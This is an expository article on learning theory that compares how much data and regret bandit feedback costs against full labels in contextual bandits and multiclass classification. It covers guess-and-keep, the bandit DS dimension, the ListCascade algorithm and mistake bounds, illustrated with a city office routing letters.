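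The algorithm first computes how often to sample each context-action pair to minimize the average uncertainty of its predictions. It then collects the data in one batch and fits a regression. On problems like the example, this lowers the bound on the error by a factor of √d, and therefore the number of samples by a factor of d. In the worst case there is no improvement. On a dataset of warfarin doses, the algorithm often needed 5,000 fewer samples than methods that sampled patients at random, although the true rewards there are probably not linear. A full-information learner could also recruit rare patients, so choosing samples this way reduces the amount of data needed without necessarily reducing how much more bandit feedback requires than full information.

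Linearity also lowers regret. Ito shows that if contexts come from a known distribution and there are at least d of them, the best regret is of order √(dT·ln K) for up to 2^d actions, so the number of actions K matters only through its logarithm. The result holds even if the weights θ change from round to round.

When θ stays fixed but the available features can depend on the learner's earlier actions, regret may be higher. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) compares the two cases for K = d actions. If the environment fixes the features in advance, regret of order √(dT) is possible, up to logarithmic factors. If it can adapt them to the learner's history, every learner has regret of at least order d^(3/4)·√T. For d = 100, these rates differ by a factor of about 3.2, so reaching the same average regret takes about ten times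 as many rounds.

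## One correct label, with a perfect rule in the class

The lower bounds for general rewards rely on actions whose rewards carry no information about each other. But in classification with one correct label, the rewards are linked, because if one label is correct, the others are wrong. If the class also contains a rule that is never wrong, the learner can permanently rule out every rule that contradicts any feedback it receives. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (Hanneke, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new virus for which each patient responds to exactly one of the available drugs. A trial on one patient shows only whether the drug given was the right one.

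### Guessing labels and keeping the correct guesses

The simplest method for this setting turns verdicts into labelled examples. Daniely and colleagues describe it in three steps:

1. For each example, guess one of the K labels uniformly at random.
2. Keep the examples with a verdict of "right", whose labels are now known, and discard the rest.
3. Give the kept examples to any supervised learner and return its rule.

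The kept examples are a fair sample, like the matching rounds in a log of random choices, so supervised learning works on them just as it would if the labels had been given rather than guessed.

For the city office with ten departments, a million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the supervised learner needed 369 labelled letters. The new method can fail by collecting too few labelled letters or an unrepresentative sample. Allowing each failure a probability of 0.005 raises the number of labels to 383. About 4,400 random guesses produce at least 383 correct ones with probability 0.995, so the office needs about 12 times as many verdicts as the supervised learner needed labels. The general proof of Daniely and colleagues uses a looser constant and would require about 11,500 verdicts.

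The method also works when no rule is perfect, with 1/ε² in place of 1/ε. Daniely and Halbertal point out that it also increases computing time by a factor of only about K, because the supervised learner runs unchanged. The argument relies on the examples being independent, so bounding mistakes on worst-case sequences requires a different algorithm.

The method's weakness is that it discards nine out of ten letters. A "wrong" verdict for department 3 does contain some information, and how much depends on which rules are in the class.

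### The same Natarajan dimension, a different price

Suppose the office has K = 100 departments and receives only 20 different printed forms. In one class of rules, any form can belong to any department, which gives 100^20 rules. In another class, the office has already narrowed each form to two possible departments, which may differ from form to form, so there are 2^20 rules, or about a million.

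The Natarajan dimension, the standard measure of complexity for supervised classification, is 20 for both classes. It is the size of the largest set of contexts that has two labellings which differ at every context and can be combined in every possible way by rules in the class. That is, whichever of the two labels we pick at each context, some rule in the class matches all the picks. With only two labels, this is the VC dimension. With full labels, both classes also need about the same amount of data, of order (20 + ln(1/δ))/ε up to logarithmic factors, since the learner only has to see each form once.

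With verdicts, the two classes require very different amounts of data. If a form has two possible departments, a verdict of "wrong" for one reveals that the other is correct, so bandit feedback is as good as full information if the learner guesses only those two. If all 100 departments are possible, a learner that tries them in turn needs about 50 copies of a form on average to find its department, and sometimes 99. Daniely and colleagues prove that the data requirements of these two kinds of class differ by a factor of order K. They conclude that no formula based only on the Natarajan dimension, or on quantities close to it, can describe how much data bandit feedback requires.

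The number of possible labels for each form explains this pair of classes, but it is not enough in general. In a third class, 19 forms have two possible departments each and the last form can go to any of the 100. To keep a fair sample, guess-and-keep has to accept every form with the same probability, which the last form limits to at most 1/100. The method therefore again needs about 100 times as much data as full labels. But a learner that tries the possible departments in turn is told "wrong" at most once for each of the 19 forms and 99 times for the last one, or 118 times in total. If every form could go anywhere, the maximum would be 1,980.

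### The bandit DS dimension

Hanneke and colleagues turn this sum of alternatives into a dimension for any class of rules. It concerns a finite set of labellings of d contexts. Suppose that for each context i, every labelling in the set has at least Nᵢ neighbours in the set, where a neighbour differs from it at context i and nowhere else. Hanneke and colleagues call such a set a pseudo-box. The bandit DS dimension, written B here, is the largest value of

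N₁ + N₂ + … + N_d

over all pseudo-boxes that the class contains, for any choice of contexts.

Nᵢ measures how uncertain the learner can remain about context i after learning the correct label of every other context. In the three classes of rules for the office, Nᵢ is the number of alternatives to the correct department, which is one for a form with two possible departments and 99 for a form with 100.

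| Possible departments for the 20 forms | Natarajan dimension | Bandit DS dimension |
|---|---|---|
| two for each form | 20 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| two for 19 forms, 100 for the last | 20 | 19 × 1 + 99 = 118 |
| 100 for each form | 20 | 20 × 99 = 1,980 |

In these classes the forms are unrelated, so every combination of possible departments occurs. The definition doesn't require this, because a class can be hard to learn without containing every combination. Suppose there are two forms and three departments arranged in a circle, and the second form always goes either to the same department as the first or to the next one round, which leaves six rules. Whichever two departments we pick for each form, at least one of the four combinations is missing, so the Natarajan dimension is only 1. But each rule has one neighbour that differs from it only on the first form and one that differs only on the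 second, so the bandit DS dimension is 2.

The DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, is the number of contexts in the largest pseudo-box with at least one alternative at each context. It plays the same role for full labels as B does for partial feedback, because one full label removes all the alternatives at a context. Each context has at most K − 1 alternatives, so B is at most K − 1 times the DS dimension, which agrees with the factor of about K from guess-and-keep. The factor is smaller when few contexts have many alternatives.

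B is also at least one less than the number of labels possible at any one context. If a form could go to infinitely many departments, B would be infinite and no number of verdicts would be enough, because after m wrong guesses the learner would still have infinitely many departments to choose from. A single label would show the learner the correct one.

### ListCascade

Guess-and-keep pays for 100 departments at every form, even if only one form has that many. ListCascade, the algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues, avoids this by narrowing down the labels in stages. It uses list learning, in which a learner may return several candidate labels for each context and is wrong only if the correct label is missing from the list. For K = 100, the algorithm works as follows:

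1. Guess uniformly among all 100 labels and keep the correctly guessed examples.
2. Use them to learn a rule that gives a list of 49 candidates for each context.
3. On new examples, guess only from the list. A correct guess now has a chance of 1/49 if the list contains the correct label.
4. Use the kept examples to learn shorter lists, and continue until each list contains a single label.

The lists shrink from 49 labels to 25, 13, 7, 3 and finally 1. These sizes come from a majority vote. To get a list of 49, the algorithm trains many list rules on growing parts of the sample, each returning 25 candidate labels, and keeps the labels that appear on more than half of the lists. At most 2 × 25 − 1 = 49 labels can appear that often.

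The algorithm pads all the lists in a stage to the same length. Every context whose list contains the correct label then has the same chance of a correct guess, so the kept examples are a fair sample of those contexts. With six stages, each may lose the correct label in at most a fraction ε/6 of contexts, so the total loss is at most ε.

Guessing from a long list takes a lot of data, but learning one is easy because only contexts with many alternatives matter. For a list of 49 candidates, the analysis counts contexts with at least 13 alternatives, and this minimum falls to 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1 in the later stages. The number of examples a stage needs is roughly the length of the list it guesses from times the number of contexts that matter. The table gives this product for two of the classes with 20 forms.

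| Stage | List before | List after | Two departments for 19 forms, 100 for the last | 100 departments for each form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 49 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
| 2 | 49 | 25 | 49 × 1 = 49 | 49 × 20 = 980 |
| 3 | 25 | 13 | 25 × 1 = 25 | 25 × 20 = 500 |
| 4 | 13 | 7 | 13 × 1 = 13 | 13 × 20 = 260 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 × 20 = 140 | 7 × 20 = 140 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 × 20 = 60 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
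| Total | | | 387 | 3,940 |

Guess-and-keep's total is 100 × 20 = 2,000 on the same scale for both classes. ListCascade needs much less data than that when only one form has many possible departments, but roughly twice as much when every form does, because its extra stages then add data without saving any. The totals leave out constants and the extra accuracy that each stage needs, so they give only a rough comparison.

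In every stage, the product is at most a constant times B, because a pseudo-box with L alternatives at each of c contexts has a total of L·c. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the number of rounds is at most of order

(B·(log₂ K)³ + K·log₂ K·ln(2·log₂ K/δ)) / ε.

K can stand here for the largest number of labels possible at any one context. Zhang and colleagues use a better list learner and divide the permitted error unequally among the stages, giving more of it to the expensive ones. This lowers the bound to order

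(B·(log₂ K)² + K·(1 + ln(1/δ))) / ε.

For K = 100, the factor multiplying B falls from about 293 to 44. At a fixed confidence, both results are of order B/ε up to logarithmic factors.

### Why fewer rounds are not enough

The matching lower bound uses a distribution that puts most of the probability on one context and makes the others rare. For example, suppose each of 20 forms can go to any of 100 departments, and ε = 0.01. One form makes up 84% of letters, and the other 19 share the remaining 16% equally. The correct department for each form is chosen at random.

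After 2,939 letters, each rare form has arrived about 25 times on average. With probability at least one half, a given rare form has arrived at most 49 times. In that case, even a learner that knows the departments of all the other forms can test at most 49 departments for this one and then make one final guess, covering at most 50 of the 100. It is therefore wrong about each rare form with probability at least 1/4, so its expected error is at least 0.04. Since the rare forms contribute at most 0.16 to the error, the error must exceed 0.01 in at least a fifth of all runs.

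In the general proof, each rare context has a probability proportional to its number of alternatives, so the learner never sees enough copies of any one. This gives a lower bound of order B/ε. If each form had only two possible departments, the same formula would give about 30 letters instead of 2,939, a ratio of 99.

The argument needs a spare context to hold the remaining probability, and not every class has one. Suppose there are 100 rules, each sending all letters to its own department. For any form there are 99 alternatives, so B = 99. But the learner can test a rule on any letter that arrives, without waiting for a rare form. Zhang and colleagues show that such a class requires exactly ⌈(1−δ)·K⌉ − 1 rounds, or 98 for δ = 0.01, however small ε is.

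An early version of the paper by Hanneke and colleagues stated the lower bound for "non-trivial" classes but did not define the term. The bound can fail even if the class has two rules that agree on one form and disagree on another. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with a common form, a rare form and 100 rules. Each of the first 98 rules sends both forms to a single department, which is different for each rule. The last two rules agree on the common form and differ on the rare one. The learner can rule out the first 98 using letters of either form, and then only has to wait for one copy of the rare form. This takes at most K − 2 + ⌈ln(1/δ)/ε⌉ rounds, which for ε = 1/K and a fixed confidence is of order K rather than K². The current version of Hanneke and colleagues' paper requires a pseudo-box with at least two contexts that reaches the full dimension B.

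Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every class. They define an anchored dimension A in the same way as B, except that at least one context has to serve as an anchor, for which no alternatives count. If A is positive, every learner needs at least

(K − 1 + (A + ln(1/δ))/ε) / 96

rounds, where K is again the largest number of labels possible at one context. The term K − 1 is the cost of testing labels on letters that are easy to come by. A/ε is the cost of testing labels on letters that are rare. For classes that meet the condition of Hanneke and colleagues, A is at least B/2, so the two lower bounds agree up to a constant.

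The difference between A and B also suggests a better algorithm. Once the learner has guessed one label correctly, it can discard every rule that disagrees with that label. The remaining rules all agree on that context, which can serve as an anchor, so their bandit DS dimension is at most A. Getting a first correct guess takes about K rounds, whatever the value of ε. At a fixed confidence, running ListCascade on the remaining rules brings the total to order K + A/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

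### When confidence is cheap

With full labels, higher confidence adds a term of order ln(1/δ)/ε to the data requirement. With arbitrary rewards, higher confidence requires about K times as much extra data under bandit feedback as under full information. For classification with a perfect rule, guess-and-keep and ListCascade also have a term of order K·ln(1/δ)/ε. Hanneke and colleagues asked whether a better learner could always reduce the data requirement to (B + ln(1/δ))/ε.

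For some classes, it can. Suppose a common form always goes to department 1, while a rare form can go to any of 80 departments, so that B = 79. The learner tries the departments in turn each time the rare form arrives. Every "wrong" rules out one department for certain, so it gets at most 79 of them. The only risk is that too few copies of the rare form arrive. Zhang and colleagues show that the number of rounds

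max{2B, 8·ln(1/δ)} / ε

is enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 3,160 letters. Lowering δ to one in a million leaves the requirement at 3,160, and lowering it to one in a million million raises it only to 4,421.

The same rate holds for a larger family of classes, in which the correct rule differs from a known basic rule only within one block of contexts. The learner follows the basic rule until it is told that a prediction is wrong. That first error identifies the block, and from then on the learner corrects its predictions one context at a time.

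### When each group needs its own evidence

In other classes, the feedback "wrong" leaves much more uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues construct one called the affine multiplexer. A version for the city office has n = 40 departments with two counters each, and a form with 40 boxes to tick. Blank forms go to the archive. All other forms go to the same department, but the learner doesn't know which one. A form goes to counter 1 if an odd number of the boxes in a secret subset are ticked, and to counter 0 otherwise. A rule therefore consists of a department and a subset of boxes, and a label names a department and a counter.

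A single full label for a non-blank form, such as "department 7, counter 1", reveals the department. The learner then only has to find the subset of boxes, and each further label gives one equation about it. With full labels, learning the class takes on the order of (n + ln(1/δ))/ε rounds.

Now suppose the learner guesses "department 3, counter 0" and the verdict is "wrong". Either department 3 is the wrong department, or it is the right one and the form belongs at counter 1. The verdict eliminates about half of the subsets still possible for department 3. It doesn't eliminate any rule for another department, because a form that belongs to department 7, for example, would have produced the same verdict whatever department 7's subset is.

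If department 3 is correct, a random guess at the counter is wrong half the time, and ten guesses in a row are all wrong about once in 1,000 runs. To be 99.9% sure of finding the right department, the learner needs about ten guesses for each of the 40 departments, or 400 nonblank forms. To succeed half the time, it needs only one guess per department, or 40 such forms.

The learner sees each form before it chooses a department, so it might look for forms that allow a more decisive test. If earlier verdicts already determine which counter department 3 would use for the new form, one more "wrong" rules out department 3. But while the learner has fewer than ten equations for each of 40 departments, the chance that the next non-blank form allows such a test for any of them is less than one in 50 million. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to show that, whatever strategy the learner follows, most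 departments remain possible until they have each received about log₂(1/δ) guesses.

After 40 independent equations, only one subset of boxes is left, and the next "wrong" rules out a department with certainty. A learner that goes through the departments this way gets at most n² + n − 1 wrong verdicts, or 1,639 for n = 40. Beyond that point, higher confidence only requires waiting long enough for forms that aren't blank.

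Zhang and colleagues therefore have two algorithms for this class:

- **Search for a correct guess:** go round the departments, guessing counters at random, until a verdict of "right" reveals the department. Then learn the subset of boxes. This takes at most 10·n·ln(1/δ)/ε rounds.
- **Exhaust each department:** collect equations for one department until a contradiction rules it out, then go on to the next. This takes at most 9·(n² + ln(1/δ))/ε rounds.

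For n ≥ 16 and divisible by four, ε ≤ 1/16 and δ ≤ 1/4, the better of the two is optimal up to a constant. The requirement is of order

(n·min{n, ln(1/δ)} + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With n = 40, the multiplexer has the same dimensions as the class with one rare form and 80 possible departments. In both, B and A are 79, and a single form can have up to 80 possible labels. The table compares their data requirements as multiples of 1/ε, omitting constant factors.

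| δ | Rare form: verdicts | Rare form: labels | Ratio | Multiplexer: verdicts | Multiplexer: labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85 | 4.6 | 18 | 189 | 45 | 4.2 |
| 10^−6 | 94 | 14 | 6.8 | 566 | 54 | 11 |
| 10^−12 | 108 | 28 | 3.9 | 1,133 | 68 | 17 |
| 10^−40 | 172 | 92 | 1.9 | 1,692 | 132 | 13 |

For the rare form, the ratio of data needed with bandit feedback to data needed with full information falls as the required confidence increases, because both learners spend more of their time waiting for the form to arrive. For the multiplexer, the ratio rises until ln(1/δ) is about n, then falls. The proven upper and lower bounds for the multiplexer differ by a constant factor of about 5,000, so the table indicates how the requirements grow but not how many letters are needed.

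The answer to Hanneke and colleagues' question is therefore no. No constant C makes C·(B + ln(1/δ))/ε rounds enough for every class. Their main result still holds, because it ignores powers of ln(1/δ) as well as powers of log K. But a formula that is accurate at high confidence must depend on more than A, B and the number of possible labels. These three numbers are the same for the multiplexer and the class with one rare form and 2n possible departments, but with δ = 2^(−n/4−2), the multiplexer requires on the order of n²/ε rounds and the other class requires on the order of n/ε.

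The multiplexer also shows that the term K·ln(1/δ)/ε in the bound for ListCascade is sometimes unavoidable. A learner designed for a particular class may do better if finding out that a guess is wrong gives it enough information about the remaining possibilities. Zhang and colleagues leave open which property of a class determines how far evidence against one possibility also counts against others.

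## One correct label, with no perfect rule in the class

If every rule in the class is sometimes wrong, a single verdict can't rule any of them out. The learner has to estimate how often each rule is right, which takes on the order of ln(N/δ)/ε² labelled examples. Guessing labels uniformly at random multiplies this number by K. A bandit learner can do better, which Daniely and colleagues had left as an open question in 2011. At high accuracy, verdicts are almost as useful as labels.

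### From K/ε² to 1/ε² + K/ε

In June 2024, Erez and colleagues published an algorithm that needs on the order of (K⁹ + 1/ε²)·ln(N/δ) verdicts. As ε shrinks, the 1/ε² term dominates, and the requirement approaches that of a learner with labels, up to a constant factor. Erez and Koren (2025), in *From Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits to Bandit List Classification*, lowered K⁹ to K⁷ and conjectured that K/ε would be enough. In May 2026, Erez and colleagues proved the conjecture up to logarithmic factors and also proved a matching lower bound.

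| Result | Order of rounds, divided by ln(N/δ) | Value for K = 10, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | K/ε² | 100,000 |
| June 2024 | K⁹ + 1/ε² | 1,000,010,000 |
| February 2025 | K⁷ + 1/ε² | 10,010,000 |
| May 2026 | K/ε + 1/ε² | 11,000 |

The two middle bounds improve on uniform guessing only when ε is very small. With ten labels, ε has to be below about 0.0001 for the first bound and 0.001 for the second. The constants make this worse, and with those in the 2024 proof, the city office would need more than 10^18 letters for the algorithm's first phase alone. The 2024 result mattered because it showed that the problem doesn't inherently require the factor of K.

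Dividing the 2026 rate by the rate for full labels gives the price of bandit feedback:

(1/ε² + K/ε) / (1/ε²) = 1 + Kε.

For K = 1,000 labels, this gives the following values. The sample sizes leave out the common factor ln(N/δ), and all columns ignore constants and other logarithms.

| ε | Labels | Verdicts, uniform guessing | Verdicts, best method | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,100 | 101 |
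| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 110,000 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

The ratio of the data needed with partial feedback to the data needed with full information falls to about 2 at ε = 1/K and approaches a constant as ε shrinks further. With few labels, the ratio is low even at moderate accuracy. For the office with ten departments and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1.5.

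The same holds for infinite classes with a finite Natarajan dimension d. The learner first uses a sample to replace the class with a finite one that contains a close match for every rule. It then needs on the order of (1/ε² + K/ε)·(d + ln(1/δ)) verdicts, up to logarithmic factors, while full-information learning needs about d/ε² labels at a fixed confidence.

### Why one correct label lowers the variance

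Uniform guessing is expensive because of the second moment of the importance-weighted estimates, r(π(x))²/p(π(x)|x). In classification the reward is 1 if the policy names the correct label y and 0 otherwise, so averaging over letters gives

E[1{π(x) = y} / p(y|x)].

Letters that the rule labels wrongly add nothing to the second moment, so the learner can keep it low just by guessing the correct label often enough. Under uniform guessing, p(y|x) is 1/K and the second moment is K times the rule's accuracy.

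Suppose 70% of letters with a certain wording belong to department 7, 20% to department 3 and 10% to department 1. The table compares guessing uniformly among ten departments with guessing each department with the probability that it is correct.

| Department the rule names | How often it is correct | Second moment, uniform guessing | Second moment, matched guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 7 | 0.7/0.7 = 1 |
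| 3 | 20% | 2 | 0.2/0.2 = 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.1/0.1 = 1 |

Matched guessing gives large weights to rare labels, but those labels are seldom correct, so the large weights seldom enter the estimate. This works because the labels' chances of being correct add up to 1. If each of ten news stories earned a click half the time, the chances would add up to 5 instead. A story shown with probability p would then have a second moment of 0.5/p. At least one of the ten stories must be shown with probability 0.1 or less, so its second moment would be 5 or more.

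In practice the learner doesn't know how often each label is correct, and if no context ever repeats, it can't find out. But it only needs low variance for the N rules in its class. Suppose it guesses by drawing a rule from a mixture and following it, and write W(a|x) for the total weight of the rules that choose label a. Consider the mixture that maximizes

E[ln W(y|x)],

which is the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability on a logarithmic scale. Shifting a little weight from this mixture to some rule h changes the objective at the rate

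E[(1{h(x) = y} − W(y|x)) / W(y|x)] = E[1{h(x) = y} / W(y|x)] − 1.

No shift can raise the objective at its maximum, so this rate is at most zero for every rule h in the class. The second moment is therefore at most 1 for every such rule, regardless of the number of labels.

For other rewards, the same steps apply to the objective E[Σₐ r(a)²·ln W(a|x)]. The bound on the second moment is then E[Σₐ r(a)²], the expected sum of the squared rewards in a context. This can be as large as K for arbitrary rewards, but is at most s if the rewards in each context sum to at most s.

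The 2024 algorithm follows an approximation of this mixture in half its rounds and guesses uniformly in the other half, which keeps the second moment below 3 and every single estimate below 2K. Bernstein's inequality then requires

n ≥ (24 + 8Kε/3)·ln(2N/δ)/ε².

For the city office with a million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 194,000 letters. The same inequality gives 617,000 for uniform guessing and 61,700 for full labels. With a thousand departments instead of ten, the requirement rises to 1.2 million letters, compared with 61.7 million for uniform guessing. These figures count only the letters the learner uses once it has a good mixture.

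### Finding the mixture

The 2024 algorithm finds its mixture by solving the optimization problem directly. The solution has to be within about 1/K² of the optimum to keep the variance low for every rule. By the paper's analysis, this takes on the order of K⁸ labelled letters. Each label takes about K random guesses to get, so the total is on the order of K⁹ guesses.

Erez and colleagues avoid the optimization problem in their 2026 algorithm, which builds a list of rules one at a time. The first phase lasts T rounds, with T of order (K/ε)·ln(N/δ) up to further logarithms. All N rules start with the same weight, and for classification each round goes as follows:

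1. The learner guesses a label for the new letter uniformly at random and receives the verdict.
2. It draws a rule at random, in proportion to the current weights, and adds it to the list.
3. If the verdict was "wrong", the weights stay the same. If it was "right", every rule in the class that would have chosen this label gets the score u = 1/(1/(2K) + f/2), where f is the number of rules from earlier rounds that choose the label, divided by T.
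4. The learner multiplies the weight of each such rule by e^(u/(2K)).

Suppose K = 1,000 and no rule on the list would have named the correct label. Rules that name it get a score of 2,000, which multiplies their weights by 2.7. If 10% of the listed rules would have named it, the score is about 20 and the weights grow by only 1%. A rule's weight therefore grows most when the rule is right and the listed rules are wrong, so the list gradually gains rules that are right where others on it are wrong.

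The second phase uses on the order of (1/ε² + K/ε)·ln(N/δ) letters. For each letter, the learner either guesses uniformly at random or follows a random rule from the list, with equal probability. At the end of the phase, it returns the rule with the highest importance-weighted estimate.

The proof that the list keeps the variance low has three parts.

1. The rules on the list can't keep collecting high scores. For any given letter, the j-th listed rule that names the correct label scores at most 2T/(j + 1). Adding this up over j gives about 2T·ln T, and a uniform guess finds the correct label only one time in K. The listed rules' total expected score is therefore at most of order (T/K)·ln T.
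2. The weight updates ensure that no rule in the class has a total score above a constant times this amount plus a term of order K·ln(N/δ).
3. Scores can only fall as the list grows. A rule's second moment under the final list is therefore at most K times its average expected score per round.

Together, these bound every rule's second moment by a quantity of order

ln T + K²·ln(N/δ)/T ≈ ln T + εK.

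The first phase can stop early, when the second moment is εK, even though εK can be much larger than a constant (it is 100 for K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1). Bernstein's inequality divides the second moment by ε², which gives K/ε, and the second phase needs that many rounds anyway.

The constants in this proof are large. The bound on the second moment contains the term 96·ln T. For K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and a million rules, T is about 1.8 million if we ignore the constants in T, so this term alone is about 1,400. Uniform guessing guarantees a bound of 1,000. The proof establishes the right order of growth, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement over uniform guessing for a class of this size.

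The 2026 algorithm also stores a weight for every rule, which limits it, like Exp4.P, to small or specially structured classes. The 2024 algorithm needs only a supervised learner that accepts weighted examples, which it calls on the order of K⁴·√ln(N/δ) times.

The 2026 paper reaches the same rate with a second algorithm, which solves a minimax problem in each round to choose its exploration probabilities. In the analysis, half of the exploration is close to uniform, and the rest is divided among actions in proportion to their expected squared rewards, much like matched guessing. The final policy is hard to use, because applying it to a single new context means solving T minimax problems.

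### What the K/ε term pays for

The K/ε term accounts for the samples needed to find the correct labels of rare contexts by trial and error, as in the realizable case. Suppose the learner knows where every letter goes except for one form, which makes up a fraction 2ε of all letters and always belongs to the same one of K departments. The learner needs about K/(4ε) letters for even a 50% chance of finding that department, or 250,000 with 1,000 departments and ε = 0.001. Erez and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the term is necessary.

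Such a class contains a perfect rule, so searching for rare labels takes the same amount of data whether or not the problem is realizable. How much more data partial feedback requires still differs between the two settings, because full-information learning needs a different amount of data in each.

| K = 1,000, ε = 0.001 | Labels | Verdicts | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect rule exists | 1/ε = 1,000 | K/ε = 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
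| No perfect rule | 1/ε² = 1,000,000 | 1/ε² + K/ε = 2,000,000 | 2 |

A perfect rule reduces the data requirement by a factor of 1,000 with labels, because the learner no longer has to measure error rates precisely, but only by half with verdicts, because the learner still has to search for rare labels. That search accounts for nearly all of the data requirement in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, comparing imperfect rules takes so many letters that the search adds little to the total.

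The search takes K/ε rounds because a verdict tests one label at a time. In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study learners that can ask whether the correct label belongs to a group of labels. If the learner may ask about any group, ten questions are enough to find one department among 1,000, since each can halve the number of candidates. With verdicts it may need 999. For the realizable case, they prove that on the order of D/ε rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the available questions can always split the candidates into two groups of similar size. D generalizes the bandit DS dimension by counting the questions needed to separate labels instead of the labels themselves.

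K/ε is also a worst case over classes of rules. It is not known whether something like the bandit DS dimension could replace K in the agnostic bound, and Hanneke and colleagues list the agnostic setting among the main directions for future work.

### A few rewarded actions per context

Many problems fall between single-label classification and arbitrary rewards. A photograph may have several correct labels, and a customer of an online shop buys only a few of its thousands of products. If the rewards in each context add up to at most s, the 2026 algorithms need on the order of

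(s/ε² + K/ε)·ln(N/δ)

rounds, again up to further logarithmic factors. Relative to the general full-information rate of ln(N/δ)/ε², the factor is s + Kε. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this is 2 for one correct label and 6 for up to five.

Erez and Koren explain why the first term grows with s. Suppose there is no context and each of K products has about an s/K chance of being bought, except one, whose chance is higher by ε, where ε is much smaller than 1/K. The outcome of showing a product has a variance of about s/K, so estimating its chance to within ε takes about s/(K·ε²) showings. Doing this for all K products takes about s/ε² rounds. With arbitrary rewards, each product's outcome could have a variance of 1/4, and the total would be of order K/ε².

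This example also shows that partial feedback can require much more data on a particular problem even when it requires little more for the class as a whole. Take s = 1 and K = 100, so that each label is correct about 1% of the time, and let ε = 0.001. A learner told only whether its guess is correct needs on the order of 1/ε², or a million, rounds. A learner shown the correct label gets evidence about all 100 labels in each round and needs only about ln K/(K·ε²), or 46,000. The ratio is 22, although the formula 1 + Kε gives 1.1, because the formula compares the hardest problem for one learner with the hardest problem for the other. The learner shown the correct label faces a harder problem when two labels are each correct about half the time. The variance is then much higher, and both learners need on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

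Some systems choose several actions at once. A shop might show m products on a page and observe which of them the customer buys. If ε now refers to the total reward per page, the 2026 paper gives a requirement of order

(s·min(s, m)/ε² + K·min(s, m)/(m·ε))·ln(N/δ).

With 1,000 products, ten on each page and at most two purchases per customer, this is (4/ε² + 200/ε)·ln(N/δ). If the shop sees only how many products the customer bought, and not which ones, it is unclear whether sparse rewards still remove K from the 1/ε² term.

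### Why learning without many mistakes stays expensive

The savings so far concern the final rule and ignore mistakes during training. Regret behaves differently. In May 2024, Erez and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret for single-label classification is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

min{N + √T, √(KT·ln N)}.

The first expression does not depend on K, but it grows with the number of rules rather than with its logarithm. It helps when the class is small and T is large. With K = 1,000, T = 100 million and 2,000 rules, N + √T is 12,000, whereas √(KT) is about 316,000. For the office with a million rules and ten departments, N is larger than √(KT) until the office has handled 10^11 letters. For a class of that size, the regret is therefore of order √(KT), up to logarithms, as it is for arbitrary rewards.

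The lower bound relies on a problem in which the learner has to give up reward to find the best rule. Suppose an office receives 100 equally common types of form and can send each copy to an archive or to one of K = 100 other departments. The archive is correct for a third of the copies of every form. For one form, the other two thirds all belong to a single department, but the office doesn't know which form this is. For each of the other 99 forms, the remaining two thirds are spread evenly over the 100 departments. Each rule in the class sends 99 of the forms to the archive and the remaining form to one of the other departments, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 rules.

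Over a million letters, the learner has two basic options:

- **Always use the archive:** this loses a third of a point on each of the 10,000 copies of the special form, for a regret of about 3,300.
- **Search for the special pair:** there are 10,000 combinations of form and department, and each test gives up the archive's one-in-three chance of being right. Testing every combination once costs up to about 3,300.

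Both losses are of order √(KT), which is 10,000 here. In general, the proof balances the two options by using about √(T/K) forms. A learner with full labels avoids the choice because it can send everything to the archive and still notice, after a few copies of the special form, that they keep belonging to the same department.

Now suppose that the office only wants a good rule at the end, so wrong guesses along the way don't matter. If there are more than 1/(3ε) forms, the special one is so rare that sending everything to the archive is within ε of the best rule. Otherwise, there are at most K/(3ε) combinations to test, so the search takes on the order of K/ε letters, up to logarithmic factors.

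When the goal is low regret, each of those guesses counts toward the total. If the learner searches for K/ε rounds and then follows a rule that falls short by ε per round, its regret from these two sources is about K/ε + εT. A larger ε shortens the search but adds more regret afterwards. The sum is smallest at ε = √(K/T), where it equals 2·√(KT).

For large classes, achieving an average regret of ε therefore takes about K/ε² rounds, compared with 1/ε² + K/ε to find a rule within ε of the best. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, these are 10 million and 110,000 rounds. Low regret takes longer because a learner that avoids wrong guesses during training collects evidence more slowly. Erez and colleagues point out in their June 2024 paper that the usual conversion, which returns one of a low-regret learner's policies at random, needs far more samples than the best method here.

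## Counting mistakes instead of examples

When some rule in the class is never wrong, a learner's regret equals its number of wrong guesses. In the online setting, an adversary picks each letter and its correct department. A mistake bound limits the number of wrong guesses on every sequence, of any length, that agrees with some rule in the class. If the learner randomizes, the bound limits the expected number of wrong guesses.

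Guess-and-keep doesn't help here because it needs independent letters. *Efficient Bandit Algorithms for Online Multiclass Prediction* (Kakade, Shalev-Shwartz and Tewari, 2008) instead adapts the classic halving algorithm. The learner names the department that the most remaining rules choose, and discards those rules if the verdict is "wrong". Each mistake removes at least 1/K of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most K·ln N mistakes, or 138 for the office with ten departments and a million rules. With full labels, the limit is 19, because at most half of the remaining rules chose the correct department whenever the learner makes a mistake, and all the others can be discarded.

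### The Littlestone dimension and its bandit version

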